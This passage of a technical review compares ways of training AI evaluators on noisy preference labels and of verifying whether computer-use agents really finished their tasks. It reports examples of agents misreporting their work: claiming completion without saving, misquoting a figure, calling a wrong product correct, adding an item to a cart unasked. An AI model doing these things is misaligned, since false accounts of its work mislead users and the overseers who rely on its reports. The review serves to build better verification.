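Much of the work on noisy preferences trains no separate evaluator. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses the policy as the scorer. The score of an output y is β ln(π(y) / π₀(y)), where π(y) is the policy's probability of producing y, π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of producing y, and β is a constant. Training applies the standard Bradley–Terry loss to these scores. If m is the labelled winner's score minus the loser's, the model gives the label a probability of q = 1 / (1 + exp(−m)), and the loss is −ln q.

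Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct this loss under the assumption that flips are random and that their rate e is known. Let L be the loss for the label as recorded and L′ the loss if the label were reversed. The debiased loss is

[(1 − e)L − eL′] / (1 − 2e).

To see why it works, let T be the loss for the true label and T′ the loss for its reverse. With probability 1 − e, the recorded label is correct and the numerator is (1 − e)T − eT′. With probability e, it is wrong and the numerator is (1 − e)T′ − eT. On average, the T′ terms cancel and (1 − 2e)T remains, so dividing by 1 − 2e gives the loss on clean labels. Practitioners also use a more cautious formula that adds eL′ instead of subtracting it, which discourages overconfidence but does not remove the bias.

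In the main test, a policy learned to write positive film reviews from 10,000 preference pairs, 40% of them with flipped labels. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews from 0 to 1. After 1,000 training steps, the debiased loss scored 0.99, the same as DPO on clean labels, while ordinary DPO scored 0.88 and the cautious formula 0.83. Chowdhury and colleagues also trained separate reward models on the flipped labels and then trained a policy on each model's rewards. Policies scored 0.94 with the debiased reward model, 0.78 with an ordinary one and 0.99 with one trained on clean labels. This is the most direct evidence that the correction helps an evaluator, but the flipped labels were exactly the kind of noise that the debiased loss assumes, and the noise rate was known.

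The correction needs far more labels as e approaches 0.5. In the team's analysis of a simplified policy, it needs about 1 / (1 − 2e)² times as many labels as training on clean data, which is 2.8 times as many when 20% of labels are flipped, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%. At 50%, the formula divides by zero because the labels carry no information about the true ones.

A second weakness of the debiased loss is that it never stops pushing the model toward each recorded label, right or wrong. The ordinary loss has a gradient of size 1 − q on a pair's margin, which shrinks as the model comes to agree with the label. The debiased loss adds a constant e / (1 − 2e), which is 2 when e is 0.4, so its gradient never falls below that constant. The pushes toward wrong labels cancel out on average over many similar examples, but a large model can fit each training pair separately, and then nothing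 cancels them. The guarantees rule this out by assuming bounded scores.

### Estimating which labels are wrong

RE-PO (Robust Enhanced Policy Optimization) also trains the policy directly but doesn't need the flip rate in advance. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, assume that every pair has a true preference and that annotator k records it correctly with probability ηₖ, the annotator's reliability. The algorithm is a form of expectation-maximization, which alternates between guessing the hidden facts and refitting the model:

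1. For each label, compute the probability w that it is correct. If the current model gives the label a probability of q, then w = qη / (qη + (1 − q)(1 − η)).
2. Train the policy with weight w on the label as recorded and weight 1 − w on its reverse.
3. Set each annotator's reliability to the average w of that annotator's labels, and repeat.

If an annotator has a reliability of 0.8 and the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.9, w is 0.97 and training proceeds almost as usual. If the model instead gives the label a probability of 0.1, w is 0.31, so training mostly follows the opposite of the recorded label. In practice, RE-PO updates the reliabilities gradually after each small batch of data.

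Cao and colleagues prove that the estimated reliabilities converge to the true ones if the model's probabilities already match the true preferences. They applied RE-PO to DPO and three related losses, using two base models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. RE-PO raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automatic comparison of chatbot responses, by up to 7.0 percentage points. In an earlier version of the paper, the largest gain depended on a good initial reliability estimate. DPO's length-adjusted win rate rose from 28.5% to 35.5% with an initial estimate of 0.9, but reached only about 31% with 0.99 or 0.75.

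The datasets in that comparison did not record who gave each label, so the algorithm treated all labels as the work of one annotator. The gains therefore do not show that it can tell good annotators from bad ones, although the final version also reports gains on a dataset with several real annotators. The proof's main condition, that the model already matches the true preferences, is also demanding, because such a model would need no further training. If the annotators share a bias, the model can learn it early, predict the biased labels with confidence and then give them high weights. RE-PO has no independent evidence for correcting this bias.

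### Ignoring implausible labels

Hölder-DPO, by Fujisawa, Adachi and Osborne (2025), in *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment*, changes how strongly a surprising label can influence the policy. Under the ordinary loss, −ln q, a label has more influence the less plausible the model finds it, so a few gross errors can pull hard. Hölder-DPO replaces this with a loss that has an adjustable setting γ. With γ = 2, the value in most of the experiments, the loss for each pair is

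2q³ − 3q².

This curve is flat at both ends. At q = 0.5, the new loss's gradient with respect to the margin has a magnitude of 0.375, not far from the ordinary loss's 0.5. At q = 0.05, the magnitude is 0.014 for the new loss and 0.95 for the ordinary one. Statisticians call a method redescending if an outlier's influence falls back to zero as the outlier becomes more extreme. Fujisawa and colleagues prove that their loss has this property and that DPO and four variants, including the debiased loss, do not.

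The trained model can then rank labels by plausibility, and a further formula estimates how many are wrong. Neither step needs a clean set of labels. In the film-review task, the estimate was accurate up to 20% flips but then levelled off, reaching only 24% when 40% of labels were flipped. Raising γ to 6 brought that estimate to 41%, but a developer who does not know the true rate cannot tell which setting gives the more accurate estimate.

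On a multilingual chat dataset with 40% of the labels flipped, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with Hölder-DPO won 63.1% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. Ordinary DPO won 58.0% and the debiased loss 57.4%, although the debiased loss had a near-perfect score in its developers' own test at the same flip rate. Comparisons between methods depend heavily on the task and training settings, and each new method tends to do best in the paper that introduces it.

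The guarantee assumes that a well-trained model assigns very low probability to wrong labels. This is reasonable for obvious mistakes, but not when people are closely divided between the two responses. If 60% of people would prefer the first response, a flipped label still has a probability of 0.4, and the loss treats it as ordinary evidence. The method therefore offers little protection for close pairs, where Wu found flips to be most harmful.

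Hölder-DPO may still be useful for cleaning data. Fujisawa and colleagues removed the labels it flagged in HH-RLHF and retrained several methods on the rest. All of them improved, and ordinary DPO on the cleaned data did better than Hölder-DPO on the original data. A developer could clean an evaluator's training data in the same way, but the flagged examples need inspection first. Many of those removed from HH-RLHF were harmful requests for which both responses supplied the requested information, so annotators had no consistent way to rank them. Deleting such examples removes contradictory labels but leaves the evaluator with fewer examples of a situation it may have to judge.

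### Dropping labels that contradict their neighbours

SelectiveRM, from Pan, Yang and colleagues, trains a separate evaluator and is designed for errors that vary from example to example. It uses a label for each output instead of comparisons, so it is the closest of the four methods to a pass/fail verifier. It assumes that similar outputs should have similar labels, and that a wrong label will usually differ from the labels of similar outputs.

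The method borrows from optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the lowest total cost. Training repeats four steps:

1. A frozen language model turns each prompt and response into a vector, so that similar texts lie close together.
2. The evaluator predicts a score for every example.
3. The algorithm computes the cost of matching each labelled example i to each prediction j. This cost is the squared distance between their vectors plus the loss between label i and prediction j.
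4. It finds the cheapest way to match a fraction κ of the examples, and updates the evaluator only on those matches.

If an example's label disagrees with the predictions for it and its neighbours, every nearby match is poor, so the algorithm leaves the example out of that update.

Pan, Yang and colleagues injected errors into three datasets and tested the evaluators on unaltered labels. SelectiveRM reduced the mean squared error of ordinary training from 0.083 to 0.063 on HelpSteer, from 0.120 to 0.107 on UltraFeedback and from 0.089 to 0.057 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best of 15 other noise-handling methods reached 0.066, 0.108 and 0.062, so other methods can provide much of the benefit. Leaving examples out mattered more than comparing neighbours, since a version that ignored the text vectors still reached 0.065 on HelpSteer. The team also used the evaluators to provide rewards for training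 a 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the model trained with SelectiveRM's evaluator had a safety score of 0.745, compared with 0.727 with the ordinary evaluator.

The developer has to choose κ, which works best near one minus the true error rate, but that rate is usually unknown. Consistent errors are a more basic problem. If annotators pass nearly every attempt that stops at the shopping cart, those labels agree with their neighbours and the algorithm keeps them. It may even discard the correct labels, because a record of an agent that filled the cart can be almost identical to one of an agent that placed the order, so a correct "fail" surrounded by passes looks like a mistake. The paper acknowledges that noise resembling a genuine pattern can defeat the method, but its experiments contain only text responses, where such near misses may be less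 common.

### How noisy are the labels?

The debiased loss requires the label error rate, SelectiveRM has a setting that must be close to that rate, and the other two methods are meant to estimate it. The available figures for the rate differ widely for HH-RLHF, which all four works below examine.

| Source | Basis of the figure | Share of labels in error |
|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and colleagues | Value of e that worked best in training | 10% |
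| Wu | Agreement between annotators and researchers | 10–15% |
| Fujisawa and colleagues | Hölder-DPO's estimate | about 25% |
| Pan, Yang and colleagues | Labels flagged by Cleanlab, an error-detection program | 39% |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Wu starts from an agreement rate of about 63%. If all disagreement came from random flips, two people would each have to mislabel about a quarter of the pairs to agree that rarely. A lower estimate makes sense only if many disagreements are differences of taste, where neither label is wrong. The 39% figure comes from judging each response separately as good or bad. In this dataset, "preferred" means only better than one alternative, so a poor response that beat a worse one can look mislabelled.

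A developer can choose the rate by trying several values and comparing accuracy on held-out labels. Random flips in those labels do little harm, because they move all the accuracies towards one half without changing which is highest. But if the held-out labels come from the same annotators, they also contain the annotators' shared biases, and the comparison will favour the value whose evaluator best reproduces them. To detect such a bias, the developer needs a sample of labels from a more reliable process, such as inspecting the order database instead of reading the agent's account.

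## Does it help to show the evaluator actions and their effects differently?

If an evaluator sees the same record for a finished task and an unfinished one, cleaner labels cannot help it tell them apart. Pan and colleagues, whose caption-reading judges missed details that the captions left out, suggested better representations of the agent's actions as one remedy. Developers have since tried two versions of this idea: giving the evaluator a clearer account of what the agent did, and letting the evaluator take actions of its own, such as opening a file or querying a database. The second approach has better evidence behind it, because the agent's record sometimes lacks the decisive fact.

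### What each record can prove

| Record | What it can establish | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Action log | What the agent tried to do | Whether the action worked |
| Agent's own report | What the agent claimed or answered | Whether the claim is true |
| Screenshot | What was visible at one moment | Unsaved edits, background processes, anything off screen |
| Caption | The details that a captioning model mentioned | Details that it omitted or made up |
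| Accessibility tree | Text, page structure, and properties such as whether a box is ticked | Images and visual layout |
| Files and databases | What the machine stored after the attempt | How the agent got there, and results that exist only on screen |

Suppose an agent edits a document and reports that it has finished, but never saves the file. The log shows the typing and the last screenshot shows the new text, but the file still holds the old text. In *VeriCUA*, Sun and colleagues' evaluator rules call evidence "attested" if it comes from the state of the task, such as a file or a screenshot taken after the action, and "asserted" if it reflects what the agent intended or claimed. A completion message is asserted, and so is a screenshot from just before a click, because it cannot show what the click did.

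Checking stored data can reveal that other evaluators wrongly passed or failed an attempt. In one Android case, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three clips. Two other evaluators passed the attempt, and only the phone's media store revealed the mistake. In another case, the agent built a playback queue in the right order. Both of the other evaluators failed it, but the app's database showed that it had succeeded.

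The agent's own words are the least reliable record of what it did. Lù and colleagues describe a user who asked for the product in the second row and second column of a page. The agent opened the second item in the first row and wrote that this was the right one, and a judge without the screenshots agreed.

### More formats, more screenshots

Lù and colleagues compared how well a judge built on GPT-4o mini did with the final accessibility tree, the final screenshot, both or neither. With neither, it had only the agent's actions and reasoning. Recall in the table is 1 minus the FNR, so for success it is the share of successful attempts that the judge passed.

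| Final state shown | Success: precision | Success: recall | Side effects: recall | Repetition: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 60.7% | 73.9% | 76.4% | 59.1% |
| Tree | 61.5% | 86.1% | 70.8% | 46.4% |
| Screenshot | 64.5% | 78.3% | 31.9% | 18.5% |
| Both | 62.1% | 81.7% | 31.9% | 16.8% |

GPT-4o mini's precision stayed between 60.7% and 64.5%, so seeing the final state hardly helped it avoid false passes. Recall improved more, especially with the tree. The screenshot made the judge much less likely to notice side effects and repetitive loops, which a single final image rarely shows. The choice of format also had little effect on precision for larger models. GPT-4o was slightly more precise with the tree (69.8% against 68.1%), and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the screenshot (69.4% against 68.8%).

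VeriCUA's results on WebArena recordings are similar. Trees helped its evaluator find enough evidence to settle more attempts, but its verdicts were no more accurate. With screenshots alone, it settled 33% of the attempts and relied on a quick first impression for the rest. Adding trees raised the settled share to 75%, but accuracy stayed at 80.0%. With trees alone, it settled 85% and was right 76.7% of the time.

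Extra screenshots can help or hurt. *Agentic Reward Modeling* compares judges built on the same underlying model, using human-labeled attempts at 361 desktop tasks. On a strong agent's attempts, accuracy was 73.8% with only the last screenshot and 83.7% with the last 15. But *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that judgments got worse as more screenshots from the same attempt were added to an input that already contained the decisive one. Adding meaningless images of the same total length did not have this effect, so the harm came from the competing content rather than the length of the input. Together, the findings suggest that more screenshots help when they add the decisive one and mostly hurt after that.

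### The Universal Verifier

Microsoft's Universal Verifier deals with this problem by choosing screenshots separately for each thing it has to check. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* describes a long pipeline, which comes down to five stages:

1. A model writes a rubric from the task alone, before any model in the pipeline has seen the attempt. When one call both wrote and scored the rubric, it tended to produce criteria that matched whatever the agent had done. The rubric may also contain conditional criteria, as in "buy organic blueberries, or if unavailable, buy non-organic". These count only if the condition turns out to hold.
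2. A model rates every screenshot for its relevance to every criterion, and the pipeline keeps the few most relevant ones for each.
3. A model scores the rubric from the agent's actions and text, then again with the selected screenshots. Where the two disagree, the screenshots take precedence. In one case the agent reported a 6.2% improvement from a research abstract that gave 2.8%.
4. A separate pass looks for side effects that no rubric could anticipate. One user only wanted to compare shipping options for a coolant sensor, and the agent put the sensor in the cart.
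5. The pipeline returns two scores. The process score is the share of the applicable points that the agent earned, and the outcome score is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done.

The process and outcome scores differ mainly when something outside the agent's control blocks it. An agent that finds the right product and then hits a login wall can get a full process score but still fail on outcome. Awadallah and colleagues filter Fara-1.5's training attempts on live websites by process score, so the training data can include well-executed attempts that didn't complete the user's task.

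The developers tested the verifier on CUAVerifierBench, which has two sets of attempts by the web agent Fara-7B. In-house experts labelled 140 attempts, and outside annotators labelled another 106 from Online-Mind2Web. The table compares the verifier's outcome verdicts with those of two older judges. The WebVoyager judge reads all the screenshots and the agent's final answer, while WebJudge reads a selection of screenshots and the full list of actions. All three ran on GPT-5.2.

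| Evaluator | In-house: FPR | In-house: FNR | Outside: FPR | Outside: FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Verifier | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| WebVoyager judge | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| WebJudge | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The Universal Verifier has the highest Youden's J on both sets, at 0.67 and 0.61. It rarely passes a failure, but it rejects nearly a third of the successes. This makes it better suited to selecting training data than to a retry loop, where it would make the agent redo those successful tasks.

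The 0.08 is the safer estimate of the false positive rate. The lead developer refined the verifier over 32 experiments by checking its agreement with the in-house labels, so those labels are no longer an independent test. Judging by the reported accuracy, the in-house set also contains only about 60 failures, too few to tell a rate of 1% from one of 4 or 5%. Even 0.08 is high when most attempts fail. The figures for the outside set imply about 18 successes and 88 failures, and the verifier accepted roughly 12 of the successes and 7 of the failures. More than a third of the attempts it accepted were failures, compared with more than 60% for the WebVoyager judge.

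Agreement with people is harder to interpret. The usual measure is Cohen's κ, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed share of matching verdicts and pₑ is the share expected if both parties gave their verdicts at random in their usual proportions. The verifier's κ with the human outcome labels was 0.64 on the in-house set and 0.58 on the outside set. Two outside annotators agreed with each other at 0.53 to 0.57, so the developers conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another.

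That conclusion depends on when the people gave their labels. The outside annotators first judged each attempt without seeing the verifier's output, then read its verdict and reasoning and could change their judgments. The verifier's κ with the annotators was 0.39 before they read its output and 0.63 after. Of the 34 outcome judgments that changed, 31 went from success to failure, in line with the verifier. Some of these changes were clearly corrections. For example, one annotator had passed an agent that was looking for the cheapest used Porsche with certain features, then read in the verifier's output that the same search results included a cheaper one. But people may also defer to a detailed explanation, and the study did not test how often they would accept a wrong one.

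The comparison also can't separate the effect of screenshot choice from the effects of the rest of the design. The developers estimate that better rubrics, which defined success more clearly, produced about half of the gain in κ on their own.

### Describing changes and checking milestones

SeekJudge gives more direct evidence about how to describe actions. For every step, one model compares the screenshots before and after the action and writes down what changed. Another looks up what the agent clicked and replaces the coordinates with the name of the button. A third model reads the resulting timeline. If it needs more evidence, it picks a screenshot and has a fourth model answer a question about it, for up to eight rounds.

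Wan and colleagues removed parts of this design and measured F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, on attempts at 278 tasks with human labels. The step column shows how well the judge found faulty steps.

| What the judge had | F1, whole attempts | F1, faulty steps |
|---|---|---|
| Changes, clicked elements, questions about screenshots | 74.9 | 45.7 |
| Changes and clicked elements | 72.6 | 38.7 |
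| Changes only | 72.3 | 40.1 |
| Clicked elements only | 67.1 | 34.3 |

Naming the clicked elements made almost no difference once the judge was given the changes on the screen, but leaving out the changes lowered performance by 5.5 points. This supports showing the judge the effects of actions, since the clicked elements alone show what the agent pressed but not what happened next. The result doesn't show whether text is better than screenshots for this purpose. The questions about screenshots helped most with finding faulty steps, which requires the judge to look at particular moments.

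The full SeekJudge system's gains over simpler judges are modest. On AgentRewardBench, a version with 9 billion parameters that Wan and colleagues trained as a judge reached 74.2% precision and 79.2% recall, compared with 69.8% and 83.1% for the simple GPT-4o judge that Lù and colleagues tested in 2025. SeekJudge is much cheaper to run than a large commercial model, so it would be useful even if it were only equally accurate.

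*OS-Themis* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) organises the record around milestones. For a request to take a photo, these might be reaching the camera and capturing the picture. One model picks the milestones, and another checks each against the screenshots before and after the relevant step. A reviewer then looks for missing or overly lenient checks, such as a failure to confirm that a change was saved, and can send the list back for revision. A final model gives the verdict.

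Across eight base models and 1,409 attempts, OS-Themis was on average 7.7 percentage points more accurate than a judge that saw the last two screens. This average somewhat overstates its advantage, because one of the eight models, GPT-5-mini, rejected nearly everything as the simpler judge. Sun and colleagues later tested a reduced version of OS-Themis on WebArena recordings, where it was 75.4% accurate, compared with 79.6% for a single-call judge. Restoring its original budget improved it only slightly.

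### Giving the evaluator actions of its own

Where it has access to the agent's machine, VeriCUA would handle a request to save a note with a given text as follows:

1. The evaluator looks around the machine to learn which applications, folders and databases exist.
2. It writes a rubric using the instruction and what it has found. The text of the note and the fact that it was saved are requirements. The folder where the app keeps its notes is only a place to look.
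3. It chooses checks for each requirement, such as taking a screenshot, reading a file or querying a database. It can only read, so it can't alter the result.
4. Fixed rules combine the findings. One confirming look at stored data is enough to meet a requirement, but it takes two separate checks to count a requirement as unmet. The attempt passes if every mandatory requirement is met and fails if any is unmet. Otherwise the evaluator abstains.

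The Universal Verifier's rubric writer sees only the task, while VeriCUA's also sees the machine after the attempt. Seeing the machine helps with unfamiliar software but risks producing criteria tailored to the attempt, a problem Microsoft's team had observed. To guard against this, VeriCUA makes every mandatory requirement follow from the instruction.

Sun and colleagues compared VeriCUA with the single-pass judge, which saw the instruction and the final screenshot, and with an evaluator that had a model write one checking script per task, with full access to the machine. The table covers Android, general desktop tasks (OSWorld) and scientific software (ScienceBoard), and abstentions again count as failures.

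| | AndroidWorld | OSWorld | ScienceBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPR, single-pass judge | 15.4% | 27.9% | 24.8% |
| FPR, generated script | 16.9% | 25.9% | 21.7% |
| FPR, VeriCUA | 7.7% | 13.9% | 5.4% |
| FNR, single-pass judge | 30.3% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| FNR, generated script | 15.2% | 21.9% | 27.5% |
| FNR, VeriCUA | 12.1% | 28.7% | 40.0% |
| Abstentions, VeriCUA | 18% | 22% | 30% |

VeriCUA at least halved the single-pass judge's false positive rate in every setting tested. The generated scripts could read the same files and databases as VeriCUA, yet they wrongly passed about as many failed attempts as the single-pass judge, so access to the machine is not enough. A script written without first inspecting the machine may query the wrong place, and it can't follow up on a surprising result.

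Part of the improvement comes from abstaining, because an undecided verdict counts as a rejection. This lowers the false positive rate when the attempt failed, but adds a false negative when it succeeded. In scientific software, VeriCUA missed as many successes as the single-pass judge, but its precision was 77.4%, compared with 42.9% for the judge.

Some of the remaining errors come from the benchmarks. Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false positives on OSWorld to mistakes in the official check. They don't give this count for the other two evaluators, so we don't know how much the corrected rates would differ.

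To isolate the effect of the code checks, Sun and colleagues also ran VeriCUA on Android with screen inspection only, then with file and database checks added.

| | Screen only | Screen and code |
|---|---|---|
| Failed attempts passed | 3 of 41 | 3 of 41 |
| Successful attempts passed | 57.6% | 87.9% |
| Attempts decided | 45% | 82% |
| Accuracy, abstentions counted as failures | 77.0% | 90.5% |

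The code checks let the evaluator recognise successes that it would otherwise have left undecided. Every additional correct decision relied on a file or an application's stored data. The test is small and the gain in recall is about ten attempts, but it is unlikely to be due to chance. The checks did not reduce false passes, which were already rare under VeriCUA's strict rules.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* reports a similar experiment with a different result. Its verifier, VAGEN, starts with the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's operations that leaves out the agent's plans and reasoning. It can reopen earlier screenshots, run commands, or operate the interface, for instance by opening the order page to check whether a purchase went through. The table gives its accuracy on desktop attempts by a strong agent and a weak one, measured against the benchmark's scripts.

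| Evaluator | Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts | UI-TARS-1.5-7B's attempts |
|---|---|---|
| VAGEN, all tools | 83.1% | 85.0% |
| Without commands and code | 82.0% | 84.5% |
| Without operating the interface | 79.4% | 80.9% |
| Without either | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| Judge reading the last 15 screenshots | 77.2% | 78.9% |

Here, operating the interface mattered more than code. This is probably because VAGEN can click through menus to reach a hidden setting, while VeriCUA's screen tools can only look at what is displayed. Either route reveals facts that the agent's record leaves out, but clicking through menus also risks changing the state that the verifier is supposed to check.

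The last two rows help separate the effect of a clearer record from that of additional checks. Without access to the environment, VAGEN still had its summary and could choose which screenshots to open. It was only about one point more accurate than the judge that read 15 screenshots, but it looked at about five images per attempt instead of 14. In this test, the clearer record mainly saved money, and the additional checks improved the verdicts.

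VeriCUA's results on recorded attempts, where no live machine remains, support the same interpretation. On OSReward's full set, VeriCUA was 87.2% accurate, using around 350,000 tokens per attempt. OSReward's single-call judge was 87.0% accurate with the same base model, and slightly outperformed VeriCUA when successes and failures were weighted equally. On the hard subset, VeriCUA was 70.4% accurate and the single-call judge 57.0%, but much of that lead came from VeriCUA rejecting more attempts in a set where 70% had failed. With equal weighting, the scores were 68.3% and 65.2%.

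### Checking the evaluator's evidence

An evaluator with good access can still misread what it finds. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called Sauron, which separates finding evidence from approving it. An investigator searches the final state and the record of the agent's actions. For each fact it uses, it submits a claim with the exact location of the source. A second component retrieves the source and checks the claim. It compares exact values directly, and for claims that need interpretation it calls a separate model that receives only the claim and the passage. A third component accepts a verdict only if the approved claims support it.

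In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to track February's spending and update a report. The saved report lists the Amazon total as $1,147, but the account data the agent retrieved shows $1,832.48. Each figure looks plausible on its own, so the error is visible only when the two are compared.

Sauron detected unmet criteria with an F1 of 0.96 on 2,586 human-labeled rubric criteria from 100 personal-assistant tasks. Gandalf, the best of four other evaluators, inspects only the final state and scored 0.92. The gap was wider on criteria about how the agent did the work, where Sauron scored 0.97 and Gandalf scored 0.90.

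The team then planted faults in 637 attempts and paired each with a clean version. Sauron detected 97% of the faults and raised a false alarm on 2% of the clean attempts. Gandalf detected 74% and raised a false alarm on 7%, even after the team gave it the full record of actions. Gandalf did worst where the agent's account conflicted with the state of the environment, for example when a save command had silently failed.

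In the team's ablations, access to the record again mattered more than claim checking. Restricting Sauron to the final state reduced F1 by 0.15, and switching off claim checking reduced it by 0.03. The first figure probably overstates the record's benefit in ordinary use, since some test cases contained planted faults that only the record could reveal. All the tasks also came from one agent that acted through software tools, so the results may not carry over to agents that operate a screen, where even a correct claim can rest on a misread image.

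Better evidence also changes the kind of error that remains. The team reviewed all 65 disagreements between Sauron and the human labels on the personal-assistant tasks. Of these, 62 were about what the criterion meant, usually because Sauron applied it more strictly, and only three were about what the evidence showed.

### Effects on trained agents

Training on more accurate verdicts should produce better agents, and the few direct tests mostly support this. In *Agentic Reward Modeling*, a 7-billion-parameter agent solved 22.4% of OSWorld tasks before training. GRPO with VAGEN's verdicts as rewards raised this to 34.3%. The next best reward, which also came from a verifier that probes the environment, raised it to 30.5%. Rewards from judges that read many screenshots produced better agents than rewards from judges that read only the last one.

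Wan and colleagues trained agents with rewards from either SeekJudge or the benchmark's own scripts. Averaged over two agents and three kinds of desktop task, the agents trained with SeekJudge solved 3.3 percentage points more of the test tasks (standard error 1.15 points). The agents trained with the scripts did better on the training tasks, so they may have adapted too closely to what the scripts check. But each kind of task had only 12 to 24 training and test tasks. SeekJudge's reward also gave partial credit for good steps, so the gain does not come only from a better view of the attempt.

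In the same experiments, Wan and colleagues trained agents with rewards from OS-Themis, which Li and colleagues had reported to improve results on AndroidWorld by 10.3%. With one base model, these agents did about as well as those trained with rewards from the scripts (22.5% against 22.9%), and with the other they did worse (25.6% against 30.2%). The strongest evidence of rejecting false claims of success is for VeriCUA and Sauron, but neither team has yet trained an agent on its verifier's verdicts.

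## Does a stronger base model make a more accurate evaluator?

A stronger base model usually makes an evaluator less likely to pass failed attempts, but it often also makes the evaluator reject more successful ones. In some direct comparisons, the evaluator became worse on balance.

It is reasonable to expect better models to judge better, since a model that can solve a task can compare an attempt with its own solution. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) argue in *JudgeBench* that more sophisticated responses require stronger judges. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Variation in Verification* that models that solve more problems are generally better at judging other models' solutions. Developers can test whether this holds for a particular evaluator by replacing only its base model and keeping its prompts and inputs fixed.

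### Two web judges with a new model

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* reports an experiment that switched the WebVoyager judge from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and WebJudge from o4-mini to GPT-5.2. The experiment compared their verdicts with human labels on the same two sets of attempts as before.

| Judge | In-house: FPR | FNR | J | κ | Outside: FPR | FNR | J | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
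| WebVoyager, GPT-4o | 0.45 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager, GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.48 | 0.26 |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.31 |

All four swaps lowered the false positive rate and raised the false negative rate. The WebVoyager judge improved on both sets. WebJudge got worse on the in-house set, while on the outside set its κ rose and its J fell slightly.

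The two measures can disagree because Cohen's κ, the chance-corrected agreement with the human labels, also depends on how many attempts the judge passes. If s is the share of attempts that succeeded and p the share that the judge passed, then

κ = 2s(1 − s)J / (s(1 − p) + p(1 − s)).

When p equals s, κ equals J. Only about one in six attempts in the outside set succeeded. WebJudge passed nearly half of the attempts with o4-mini and about a third with GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2's pass rate was closer to the true success rate, which raised κ even though J, which measures how well the judge separates successes from failures, fell slightly. The fall in J is too small to matter, because the outside set has so few successes that three attempts account for the whole rise in WebJudge's false negative rate.

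Whether the in-house result is a loss depends on how the evaluator is used. With o4-mini, WebJudge accepted about 54 successes and 13 failures. With GPT-5.2, it accepted 35 successes and 4 failures. For selecting training data, the GPT-5.2 version is more precise, at about 90% instead of 81%, but it supplies a third fewer good examples. In a retry loop, it would make the agent redo 46 finished tasks instead of 27.

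### One verifier on seven models

The developers also ran their own Universal Verifier with seven different base models. The verifier scores an attempt against a rubric, using screenshots chosen for each criterion. In the first four result columns below, each model wrote its own rubrics and scored attempts against them. In the last column, every model used rubrics written by GPT-5.2. All figures are for the in-house set.

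| Model | FPR | FNR | J | κ | κ with GPT-5.2's rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| o4-mini | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| o3 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.00 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.68 |

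Agreement rose up to o3 and then levelled off. The last five models differ by about as much as repeated runs of a single configuration, where identical prompts produced κ values from 0.64 to 0.71. Better rubrics helped o4-mini but not GPT-4o, so GPT-4o's main weakness was probably in reading the evidence.

The developers' figures suggest that the Universal Verifier's advantage comes about equally from its design and its base model, although they credit only the design. On GPT-4o, the WebVoyager judge had a κ of 0.31 and the Universal Verifier 0.53, so the design added 0.22. Moving the Universal Verifier to o3 added another 0.19. The design's share may be overstated, because the lead developer refined the verifier against these same labels.

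### Hard cases

In the VeriCUA paper, Sun and colleagues replaced Gemini 3 Flash with the larger Gemini 3.1 Pro in several evaluators and tested them on OSReward's 284 hard cases. They ran reduced versions of OS-Themis and of CUAJudge, which derives a checklist from the task and checks it against sampled screens in one call. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes passed and the share of failures rejected, or (1 + J) / 2. The approximate error rates in the table are calculated from the two accuracies and the 70% share of failures.

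| Evaluator, Flash → Pro | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-call judge | 57.0 → 61.6 | 65.2 → 61.6 | 56% → 38% | 14% → 38% |
| CUAJudge | 63.4 → 62.7 | 62.5 → 58.4 | 35% → 31% | 40% → 52% |
| OS-Themis | 65.7 → 66.1 | 63.2 → 61.1 | 30% → 26% | 43% → 52% |
| VeriCUA | 70.4 → 73.1 | 68.3 → 69.2 | 26% → 21% | 37% → 41% |

Every evaluator became stricter with the stronger base model. Most attempts in the set were failures, so stricter judging raised plain accuracy, and the single-call judge gained 4.6 points even though it became worse at telling successes from failures. VeriCUA, which looks for evidence in the recording before it decides, was the only evaluator whose balanced accuracy rose. Its plain accuracy rose by 2.7 points, or about eight attempts.

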